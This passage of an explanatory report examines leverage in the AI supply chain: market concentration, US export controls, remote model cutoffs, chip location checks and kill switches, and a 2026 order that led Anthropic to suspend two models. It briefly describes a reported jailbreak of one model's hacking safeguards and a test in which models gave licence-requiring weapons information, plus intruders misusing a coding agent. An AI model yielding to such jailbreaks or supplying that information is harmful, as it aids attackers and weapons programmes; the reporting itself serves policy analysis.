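# Leverage in the AI supply chain: cutting off remote access compared with withholding physical inputs

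## What is a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, and when does it give leverage?

The AI supply chain is the series of industries that turn minerals into chips, install the chips in data centres, and use the data centres to train and run AI models. At several stages, one country or a few firms dominate. Such a stage is a chokepoint if buyers have no ready substitute. Governments care about chokepoints because they may give leverage, which is the ability to change another actor's decision by threatening or imposing a loss.

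A state can apply pressure through AI in two main ways. It can end foreigners' remote access to models and computing power on servers under its jurisdiction, or it can withhold physical inputs, above all the machines that print circuits onto advanced chips. The usual legal instrument for both is an export control, a law that forbids anyone to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to pass them to foreigners, without a government licence. Officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

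The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in this way since October 2022, and its controls also cover chipmaking machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so.

### The supply chain, stage by stage

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration across most of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu's scores range from about 1,150 for the use of AI models to 9,804 for gallium, so on this measure the most concentrated markets are those furthest from the user.

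Chips and the equipment around them need refined minerals, and China does most of the refining. Gallium is the extreme case. It isn't rare, and refiners recover it as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. The concentration is in processing rather than deposits, so other countries could in principle build their own plants.

**Chipmaking machines.** Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older chips need deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

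**Chip factories.** Most designers of AI chips own no factory and order from a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is by far the largest. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives it 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC at 73%. Both figures cover cheap chips as well as advanced ones, so they understate TSMC's share of the processors that matter for AI, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts at around 90%.

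The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. Each chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which three firms make. A further step called advanced packaging joins the two, and TSMC also does nearly all of this packaging.

**Data centres** house the chips, and their owners often rent out computing time as a "cloud" service. American firms lead. In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80% of cloud revenue and fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year, according to Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, write that about 90% of the computing power that developers use to build and run the most capable models is in the United States and China. Electricity is also a bottleneck, since a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, but no foreign supplier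 controls it.

The market for **trained models** looks far more concentrated when counted by the developer's country than by firm. On OpenRouter, a website that passes requests to many models, no provider had as much as a fifth of the traffic in July 2026. By country, Akimitsu's index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is provisional and based on only 23 models released up to July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese and American organisations together released nine-tenths of the leading models. Concentration by country matters more for leverage because a customer whom one American firm turns away can go to another, but the US government has jurisdiction over both.

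Counts of leading AI models by country depend on which models the compiler considers "leading". China is ahead in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, while Sim and colleagues count 40 leading models from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe.

| Stage | Who leads, and where | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China | 99% | Akimitsu |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | Akimitsu |
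| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Chip factories (all chips made to order) | TSMC, Taiwan | 72.5% | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | 100% between them | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% | Akimitsu |
| AI chips | Nvidia, United States | 86% | Akimitsu |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, United States | 63% between them | Akimitsu |
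| Leading models released in 2025 | China (79 of 164) and United States (68) | 90% between them | Akimitsu |

### Closed and open-weight models

The last stage is access, which works differently for two kinds of model. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a cloud partner. A user sends a request over the internet with a key that identifies the account. The server checks the key, runs the request through the model and sends back the answer. The user receives only the output, never the model, and has to send a new request for every answer. So the developer can refuse an account or a whole country at any moment, and can also read what people ask.

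The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Users can download a copy and run it where they like, and Sim and colleagues point out that nobody can retract it afterwards. But users still need hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for the memory of a single chip. Moonshot can't cut off a company that has downloaded the model, but if the company runs it on rented American servers, the owner of the servers can.

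### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade gives one country power over another in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, using Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours in the 1930s as his main case. When a large country draws a small one into trade, that trade may be minor for the large country but vital for the small one, so only the small country has reason to fear a threat to stop it. Hirschman also described a "supply effect". As Barry Eichengreen explains it in an essay on interest.co.nz, a state can use trade to stockpile resources and shift its purchases towards reliable partners, which makes it harder to coerce. Eichengreen sees the same behaviour today in semiconductors and rare earths.

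Hirschman looked at pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, looked at networks. They observe that networks tend to grow lopsided because newcomers connect to whichever member already has the most connections. SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment instructions, had about 500 users in 1977 and some 11,000 by 2016. A bank that wants to deal with the others has little choice but to join. Farrell and Newman call such a central point a hub. They argue that a state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can see everyone.

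Both effects also apply to closed AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected intruders using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could observe this activity because it ran through the company's own service. If the intruders had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have observed the activity.

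Lithography machines fit Farrell and Newman's theory less well, because nothing passes through ASML once a customer has taken delivery. They distinguish hubs from the older situation in which one state relies on another for a good and has no second supplier. Withholding a lithography machine is closer to that older situation, which Hirschman described. Physical supply also allows some monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that a narrow supply chain makes new chips easier to track, since they come from few sources. But a record of where hardware went doesn't show how it was used.

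The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had argued that global networks have several hubs, that dependence is mutual, and that imbalances shrink as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman answer with case histories of SWIFT and the internet, which they describe as a "plausibility probe". The cases make the mechanism believable but cannot show how often it works. They also don't refute the point about mutual dependence, because a supplier who refuses a customer also loses the sale.

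### Holding a chokepoint, using it, and getting something for it

Holding a chokepoint does not guarantee that the holder can use it, or that using it will get him what he wants. Suppose the only heating oil dealer in a village wants a neighbour to give up a right of way across the dealer's yard. The dealer holds a chokepoint, but he may be unable to cut off the neighbour's oil because his business partner refuses or his contract obliges him to deliver. If he does stop deliveries, the neighbour may burn wood all winter and keep the right of way.

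Farrell and Newman say a state can use a hub only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over it, and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. If the hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the governments have to act together. Writing in 2019, they judged that the United States could watch internet traffic but lacked the institutions to demand the exclusion of other states. That has changed, at least for AI models, as shown by the US directive that led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide in June 2026.

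Using a chokepoint causes a loss whose size has little to do with the input's price. Akimitsu derives this from the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. If a metal accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 0.1% to that cost, which is too little to make anyone change a policy. But if the metal does not arrive, the factory cannot make the chip. Refusing to supply an input can therefore give strong leverage even where the trade is worth very little money.

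Losing a supply can hurt the target without producing a concession, and the literature tends to blur the two. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its network position to gain "a bargaining advantage", but an actor can have that advantage and still not win a concession. Akimitsu writes that China has "already used that leverage" over gallium, and cites as evidence that China introduced export licensing in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. This shows that China could use the chokepoint and that the ban hurt, but the higher price is not evidence that any government changed a decision to get the gallium back.

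How a target responds depends largely on its alternatives. Sim and colleagues list the things to check: how concentrated the supply is, whether a substitute exists, what switching costs and how long replacement takes. According to Bartha (2026), in *Hosting is not capturing*, foreigners have a chokepoint when a country gets something vital through a single channel they control, but not when it can get the same thing through several independent channels. The holder's power therefore lasts only as long as the target stays dependent, and a threat gives the target a reason to reduce that dependence. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the world's communications infrastructure, and Germany responded to its dominance of undersea cables by trying to develop wireless.

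A state may also practice denial, which means withholding something without seeking a concession. A government that only wants its rival to have fewer AI chips can succeed even if the rival concedes nothing. Much of what people call leverage over advanced chips is probably better described as denial.

### A flow of service and a stock of machines

Ending access to a closed model stops the flow of answers to the user. The loss is complete at the cutoff, then shrinks if the user finds another model that is good enough.

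Withholding machines stops a customer from adding to its stock, but the machines it already owns (its installed base) keep working. For example, a chipmaker with 100 machines might plan to buy 20 more each year. If deliveries stop, after one year it has 100 machines instead of 120, a shortfall of about 17%. After five years it has 100 instead of 200, a shortfall of 50%. This example ignores wear and assumes that nobody else learns to build the machine. The loss starts near zero and grows for as long as the customer cannot find a replacement.

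The same difference shapes the proposals in *An International Agreement*, which outlines a treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would let members bar non-members from renting chips or querying models remotely. The paper presents chip factories as a greater concern, because a country could join the treaty, build up its own chip industry, then leave and keep producing chips for years.

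Both software and hardware can be either a flow or a stock. A chipmaker uses up gallium, so a gallium ban cuts off a flow, and how soon the ban takes effect depends on how much gallium the chipmaker has stored. Downloaded model weights are a stock, like a machine that has already been delivered. An AI chip is part of the stock of a company that buys it, but a company that rents the same chip in a foreign data centre can lose access to it as quickly as to a closed model. Lithography machines need spare parts and engineers, so their owners still depend on the supplier to some degree.

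## How can an AI model or chip be switched off remotely, and who can order it?

Cutting someone off from AI remotely requires a technical control and the authority to use it. The control usually belongs to a company, such as a model's developer or a data centre's owner. Governments mostly act by ordering the company to use it, but companies can also act alone. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet service without any order from the US government.

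### Six points of control

The table starts with the user's account and works back up the supply chain to the machines that make chips.

| Point of control | Who holds it | Speed | How selective it is | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Developer, or a firm that resells the model | From the next request | One account | Downloaded weights; the same person under another name |
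| Model endpoint | Developer or cloud host | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses the model, or everyone in a region | Downloaded weights |
| Cloud platform | Owner of the data centre | Minutes to hours | One customer and everything it runs there | Customers' own servers; isolated systems |
| Updates and support | Maker of the software or machine | Gradual | One customer or product | The version already installed |
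| Chip | Designer, if it has built in a switch | At once, if the chip is connected | One chip | Chips without the switch |
| Chipmaking machine | Manufacturer | Reportedly at once by remote command; gradual if it refuses service | One machine | Chips the machine has already made |

A developer can close an account by cancelling its key, but may know little about who is using it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that export law often depends on a user's nationality and location, and that users can lie about both. The same technical answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African living in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia.

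An endpoint is the network address at which a server takes requests for a particular model. The developer can close it without knowing anything about the users, but then everyone loses access to the model. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched two models off for everybody within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A developer can instead refuse connections from one country's internet addresses. This doesn't affect users elsewhere, but people in that country can get around it by connecting through a server in another country.

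Cloud companies have wider control because customers run whole systems on the companies' machines. Chavez lists accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure among the things American providers control. A provider that closes a customer's account stops everything the customer runs there, including any open-weight models.

American providers now sell "sovereign" clouds to foreign customers who worry about this. EU residents operate Amazon's version. Microsoft has committed to keeping a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop service. Google offers a cloud that can be air-gapped, meaning disconnected from outside networks. Chavez thinks none of this can stop a cutoff, since a sanctions order overrides any contract, but that it can slow one down and give a partner grounds to challenge it. If data is encrypted with a key that only the customer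 holds, the provider can't hand over readable data, but it can still turn off the machines.

Chavez's view does not fully hold for air-gapped systems. The US government could order Google to stop supporting one, but no remote command would reach the machines, which would keep working until they needed a repair or an update.

Withholding updates and support is also slower, because installed software keeps running while unrepaired faults and security holes build up. Kellerman reports in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the American F-35 fighter has no kill switch but needs constant maintenance and software updates, which leaves its owners dependent on the United States. The US government has sometimes softened such cutoffs. After it banned the products of the Russian security company Kaspersky, it let American users receive updates for a time, and it issued licences that kept existing networks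 of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei running. Chavez stresses that these measures were discretionary and that no rule obliged the government to repeat them.

### Sanctions and export controls

The US government mainly relies on two statutes to order a cutoff. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury Department can sanction a named person or organisation, which bars American firms from doing business with them. If the target rents a cloud server from one American company and subscribes to an AI model from another, both companies must end the service. Sanctions are therefore most useful when the government knows exactly whom it wants to cut off.

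The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows broader orders. The Commerce Department can use it to stop the supply of American technology to a country, for a particular purpose, or to a category of users, including everyone of a given nationality. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, which allow it to revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice" (quoted in Chavez).

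A new regulation normally goes through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal and waits for the public's views. BIS can avoid this delay by sending a company an is-informed letter, which imposes an immediate licence requirement for a certain item or customer. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic in June 2026. The letters can stay private, so outsiders may have to guess what BIS has ordered and on what grounds.

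The deemed-export rule also applies export controls to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in its California office, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents. An AI developer's own staff may be the people most directly affected, because an engineer on a work visa could need a licence to use a model they helped build. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule out of concern for American business.

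### When does using a model count as an export?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) traditionally did not treat remote access to computing as an export. In January 2009 it advised that selling computing capacity over a network falls outside the export rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any commodity, software or technology, and it repeated this position in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took a similar view of software on American servers. Foreigners could use the software from abroad as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technical knowledge.

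A closed model fits that description well. Rozenshtein considers what BIS could claim to control if it still wanted to stop foreigners from using such a model.

A government could control the export of a model's weights, which one commentator thinks are the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control would apply to the developer's foreign employees and not to its foreign customers.

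BIS could also control what the model writes. The regulations cover information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute tested whether publicly available models from four leading American developers produce such information. Working with an expert on the separate rules for military technology, the institute asked plain questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment, without using tricks to get past the models' safeguards. Every model gave information in at least one category that would probably need a licence. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so the test shows that the legal problem exists but not how much a foreign military would gain.

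The institute also argues that the developer should count as the exporter, since it decides who gets access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even when a user has tricked the model into answering.

A control on dangerous answers is much narrower than a ban on foreign users, most of whom never ask for such answers. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on this basis, the Commerce Department would have to argue that the developer's safeguards cannot block dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed in June 2026 about whether safeguards could do this.

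Lastly, BIS could claim that remote use is an export, which would contradict the advice it has given since 2009. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework behind the June order plausible on its face but is far from sure that it covers remote use. McGuire thought there were probably ways to make it work, but that it was hard to tell without seeing the letter.

### Model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

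The Biden administration had already tried to control model weights in January 2025, when it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with chips. It divided countries into three tiers, with nearly free access for 18 close allies, caps for most others, and a presumption that export licenses would be refused for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

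For models, the rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts this at ten times the number used to train models such as GPT-4. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a realistic average for a large training run, 25,000 H100s would need about four months to reach the threshold.

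Under the rule, a developer needed a licence to send the weights of such a model abroad, even to its own servers, although approved companies could move weights freely to data centres in the allied countries. The rule also covered models that foreigners trained on American-controlled hardware, but it did not apply to published weights. CSIS noted that this created an awkward incentive, because foreign developers could escape the rule by publishing their weights.

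BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule, but it did not formally revoke the controls on weights until November 2026. When BIS sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026, the earlier controls on weights were still formally in effect, but the administration had chosen not to enforce them.

### Bringing remote access under export law

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the legal doubt. BIS currently has power over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. The bill would add remote access to this list and let BIS require licences and impose penalties for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) that, under the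 version the House passed, the Commerce Department could require a licence if it found that use of the equipment could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill's supporters are mostly worried about rented chips. A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent them in a Malaysian data centre, for example. The bill would probably do less about closed models, because it covers remote access only to items already under export control. Advanced chips are controlled, but model weights no longer are, at least under the Diffusion Rule. To stop foreigners from using a particular model, BIS would first have to control that model, by regulation or by an is-informed letter. The bill would then remove the objection that remote use isn't an export.

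Critics think the bill gives Commerce too much discretion. The Blaze's opinion piece *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) accepts that there is a loophole for rented chips but argues that lawmakers should distinguish between kinds of access. The case for licensing is stronger for the weights of a leading model, because obtaining them gives someone a lasting capability that sending questions to a monitored service does not.

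The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

BIS restricted remote access without waiting for the Senate. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made some chip exports to China conditional on the buyer screening its own users for unauthorised remote access. A much wider rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

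The threshold for "large" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that BIS uses for chips. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that under the Diffusion Rule companies could have exported more than twice this amount without a licence. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked data centres. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), an exporter also needs a licence if the data centre will use the chips to train or supply models for the restricted companies.

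The rule gets around the 2009 advice by regulating the hardware. Suppose a data centre in Singapore bought its chips legally for local customers and now rents them to a Chinese company. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", for which the operator needs a licence. The rule has no exception for data centres that American companies run. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue.

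BIS may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access, and then acted without one.

Congress may soon grant the authority to restrict remote access to chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions against Chinese AI firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Senator David McCormick, who backed those provisions, is also one of the senators behind the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act, so much of that act's substance could become law through the AI Overwatch Act. Congress had not yet passed the defence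 bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

### Checking where a chip is

A licence for a chip has little effect if the buyer can smuggle the chip to another country. One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a computer whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the answer arrives after *t* seconds, the chip can be at most 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres from that computer, because the signal has travelled there and back.

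If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore answers a computer there within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Slow equipment or a roundabout cable can make a chip look farther away than it is, but the owner can't make it look closer. The owner could still leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place, so the chip can sign each answer with a secret key that only it holds.

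Kellerman describes a start-up's demonstration in which an Nvidia H100 exchanged such messages with Google data centres around the world. By combining the chip's distances from these centres, the company could locate it to within 500 kilometres. That is precise enough to show that a chip had moved from Singapore to Shanghai, but not that it had crossed the bridge from Singapore to Malaysia.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, must run its Fleet Intelligence software. A program on the customer's servers sends Nvidia data about the chips. The system uses this data and signal delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system covers more than 100,000 chips. On the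 two newest chip generations, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

The program can only read data, so Nvidia can't use it to turn a chip off. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement. Tracking also wouldn't expose a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia, since the chip stays where the licence requires.

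The Chip Security Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would make some form of checking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad.

The definition is much wider than the name, which suggests a device inside the chip. It also includes periodic audits at the buyer's site, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Commerce would choose among the options. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move evidence out beforehand, and says that nuclear inspections are done at random or at short notice for this reason. The objection seems right, though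 the quoted text doesn't stop Commerce from ordering surprise visits.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its decision two weeks later to impose tracking on its own customers makes the account easy to believe.

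### Off switches in chips and lithography machines

The Chip Security Act is about finding chips, not disabling them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version does not require companies to build in a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went further, proposing that a chip should deactivate itself or limit what it can do if it detects that it is in an unauthorised place. Kellerman worries about the power this would give the United States, and thinks the government could plausibly order companies to disable chips abroad in wartime. Such an order would work only if the chips had a suitable off switch.

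A switch that relies on a command from outside is also easy to defeat, because the owner can disconnect the chip from the internet. Designers could instead make the chip work only while it receives regular permission, so that disconnecting it would stop it. But this would be much riskier for honest customers, since a network failure or a dispute with the supplier could shut down their data centres.

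China's government has treated the possibility of remote shutdown as a security threat. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American calls for location tracking and claims that the technology for remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer wrote in August that the company's chips have no back doors or kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them.

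The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door when it summoned Nvidia. Outsiders can't easily verify Nvidia's denial either, because they would have to examine the chip's design and internal software. The episode shows that a buyer who suspects a chip has a remote control has a reason to look for another supplier, even if the control doesn't exist.

The claim that lithography machines can be switched off remotely comes from the press. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that the company had reassured Dutch officials about this ability. EUV machines are the most advanced, and ASML does not sell them to China. The report did not establish that ASML can also disable the older DUV machines in Chinese factories. Nobody is publicly known to have used such a switch.

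ASML can also weaken a machine from afar in a more ordinary way, by no longer sending engineers and parts. The Match Act, the third bill in the American defence package, originally banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reports that lawmakers softened the ban before they attached the bill, so that companies would instead need American permission for the work. If the bill passes in this form, the American government could keep the machines running or let them deteriorate by granting or refusing service licences.

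## What happened when access to AI models and other remote services was cut off?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using either version, and within hours both were unavailable to everyone.

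According to Chavez, this was the first time the United States had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. Comparing it with earlier cutoffs of email, satellite internet and military intelligence helps show what was unusual about it.

### The order of 12 June

The trouble began at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", or a way past the safeguards, in Fable 5, and that Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

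On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to provide the Mythos or Fable models to any foreign destination or person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

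Two news agencies saw the letter and described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Lutnick noted a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (The Straits Times) that he gave no basis for the restrictions and only cited laws that deal with this kind of risk. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named a risk without giving evidence for it, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details.

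According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's legal grounds were a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against supplying military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

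Anthropic cut off Americans too because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a French engineer working in Chicago was also barred from using the models. Giving access to a barred person carried criminal penalties, so switching the models off for everyone was the safe choice.

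Customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services also lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their daily operations stopped in the middle of tasks and usually had no claim under their contracts. Their continuity plans covered a supplier's failure, but not a government order for a working supplier to stop.

The damage was limited, however. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could still use an older model. They had also had the newest one, Fable 5, for only three days. A customer that lost every model from a developer after years of use would be much worse off. The organisations with Mythos 5 probably lost more, since Anthropic describes that version as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

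### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

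Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In one case in Amazon's report, the model also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit a weakness. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

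If those tests are right, the order kept very little from an attacker, who could have used a Chinese model instead. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts argued similarly in an open letter to the government. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that they wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

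Anthropic's public technical case is stronger than the government's. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but it named the models it tested and described what they could do, while the government's case came mostly from Sacks and unnamed officials. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

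Whether Anthropic refused to help is harder to judge, because both versions rest largely on anonymous sources. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had at first dismissed the jailbreak as "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release.

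The jailbreak doesn't fully explain the order. It bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted users, so the discovery gave little new reason to restrict Mythos 5. Concern about who those users were would better explain the decision. Albergotti (2026), citing one source, reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party got access to a Mythos model. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had ended its access without needing a threat.

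Anthropic was already in a dispute with the US government. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, which is odd if those abilities were the only concern.

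### How access came back

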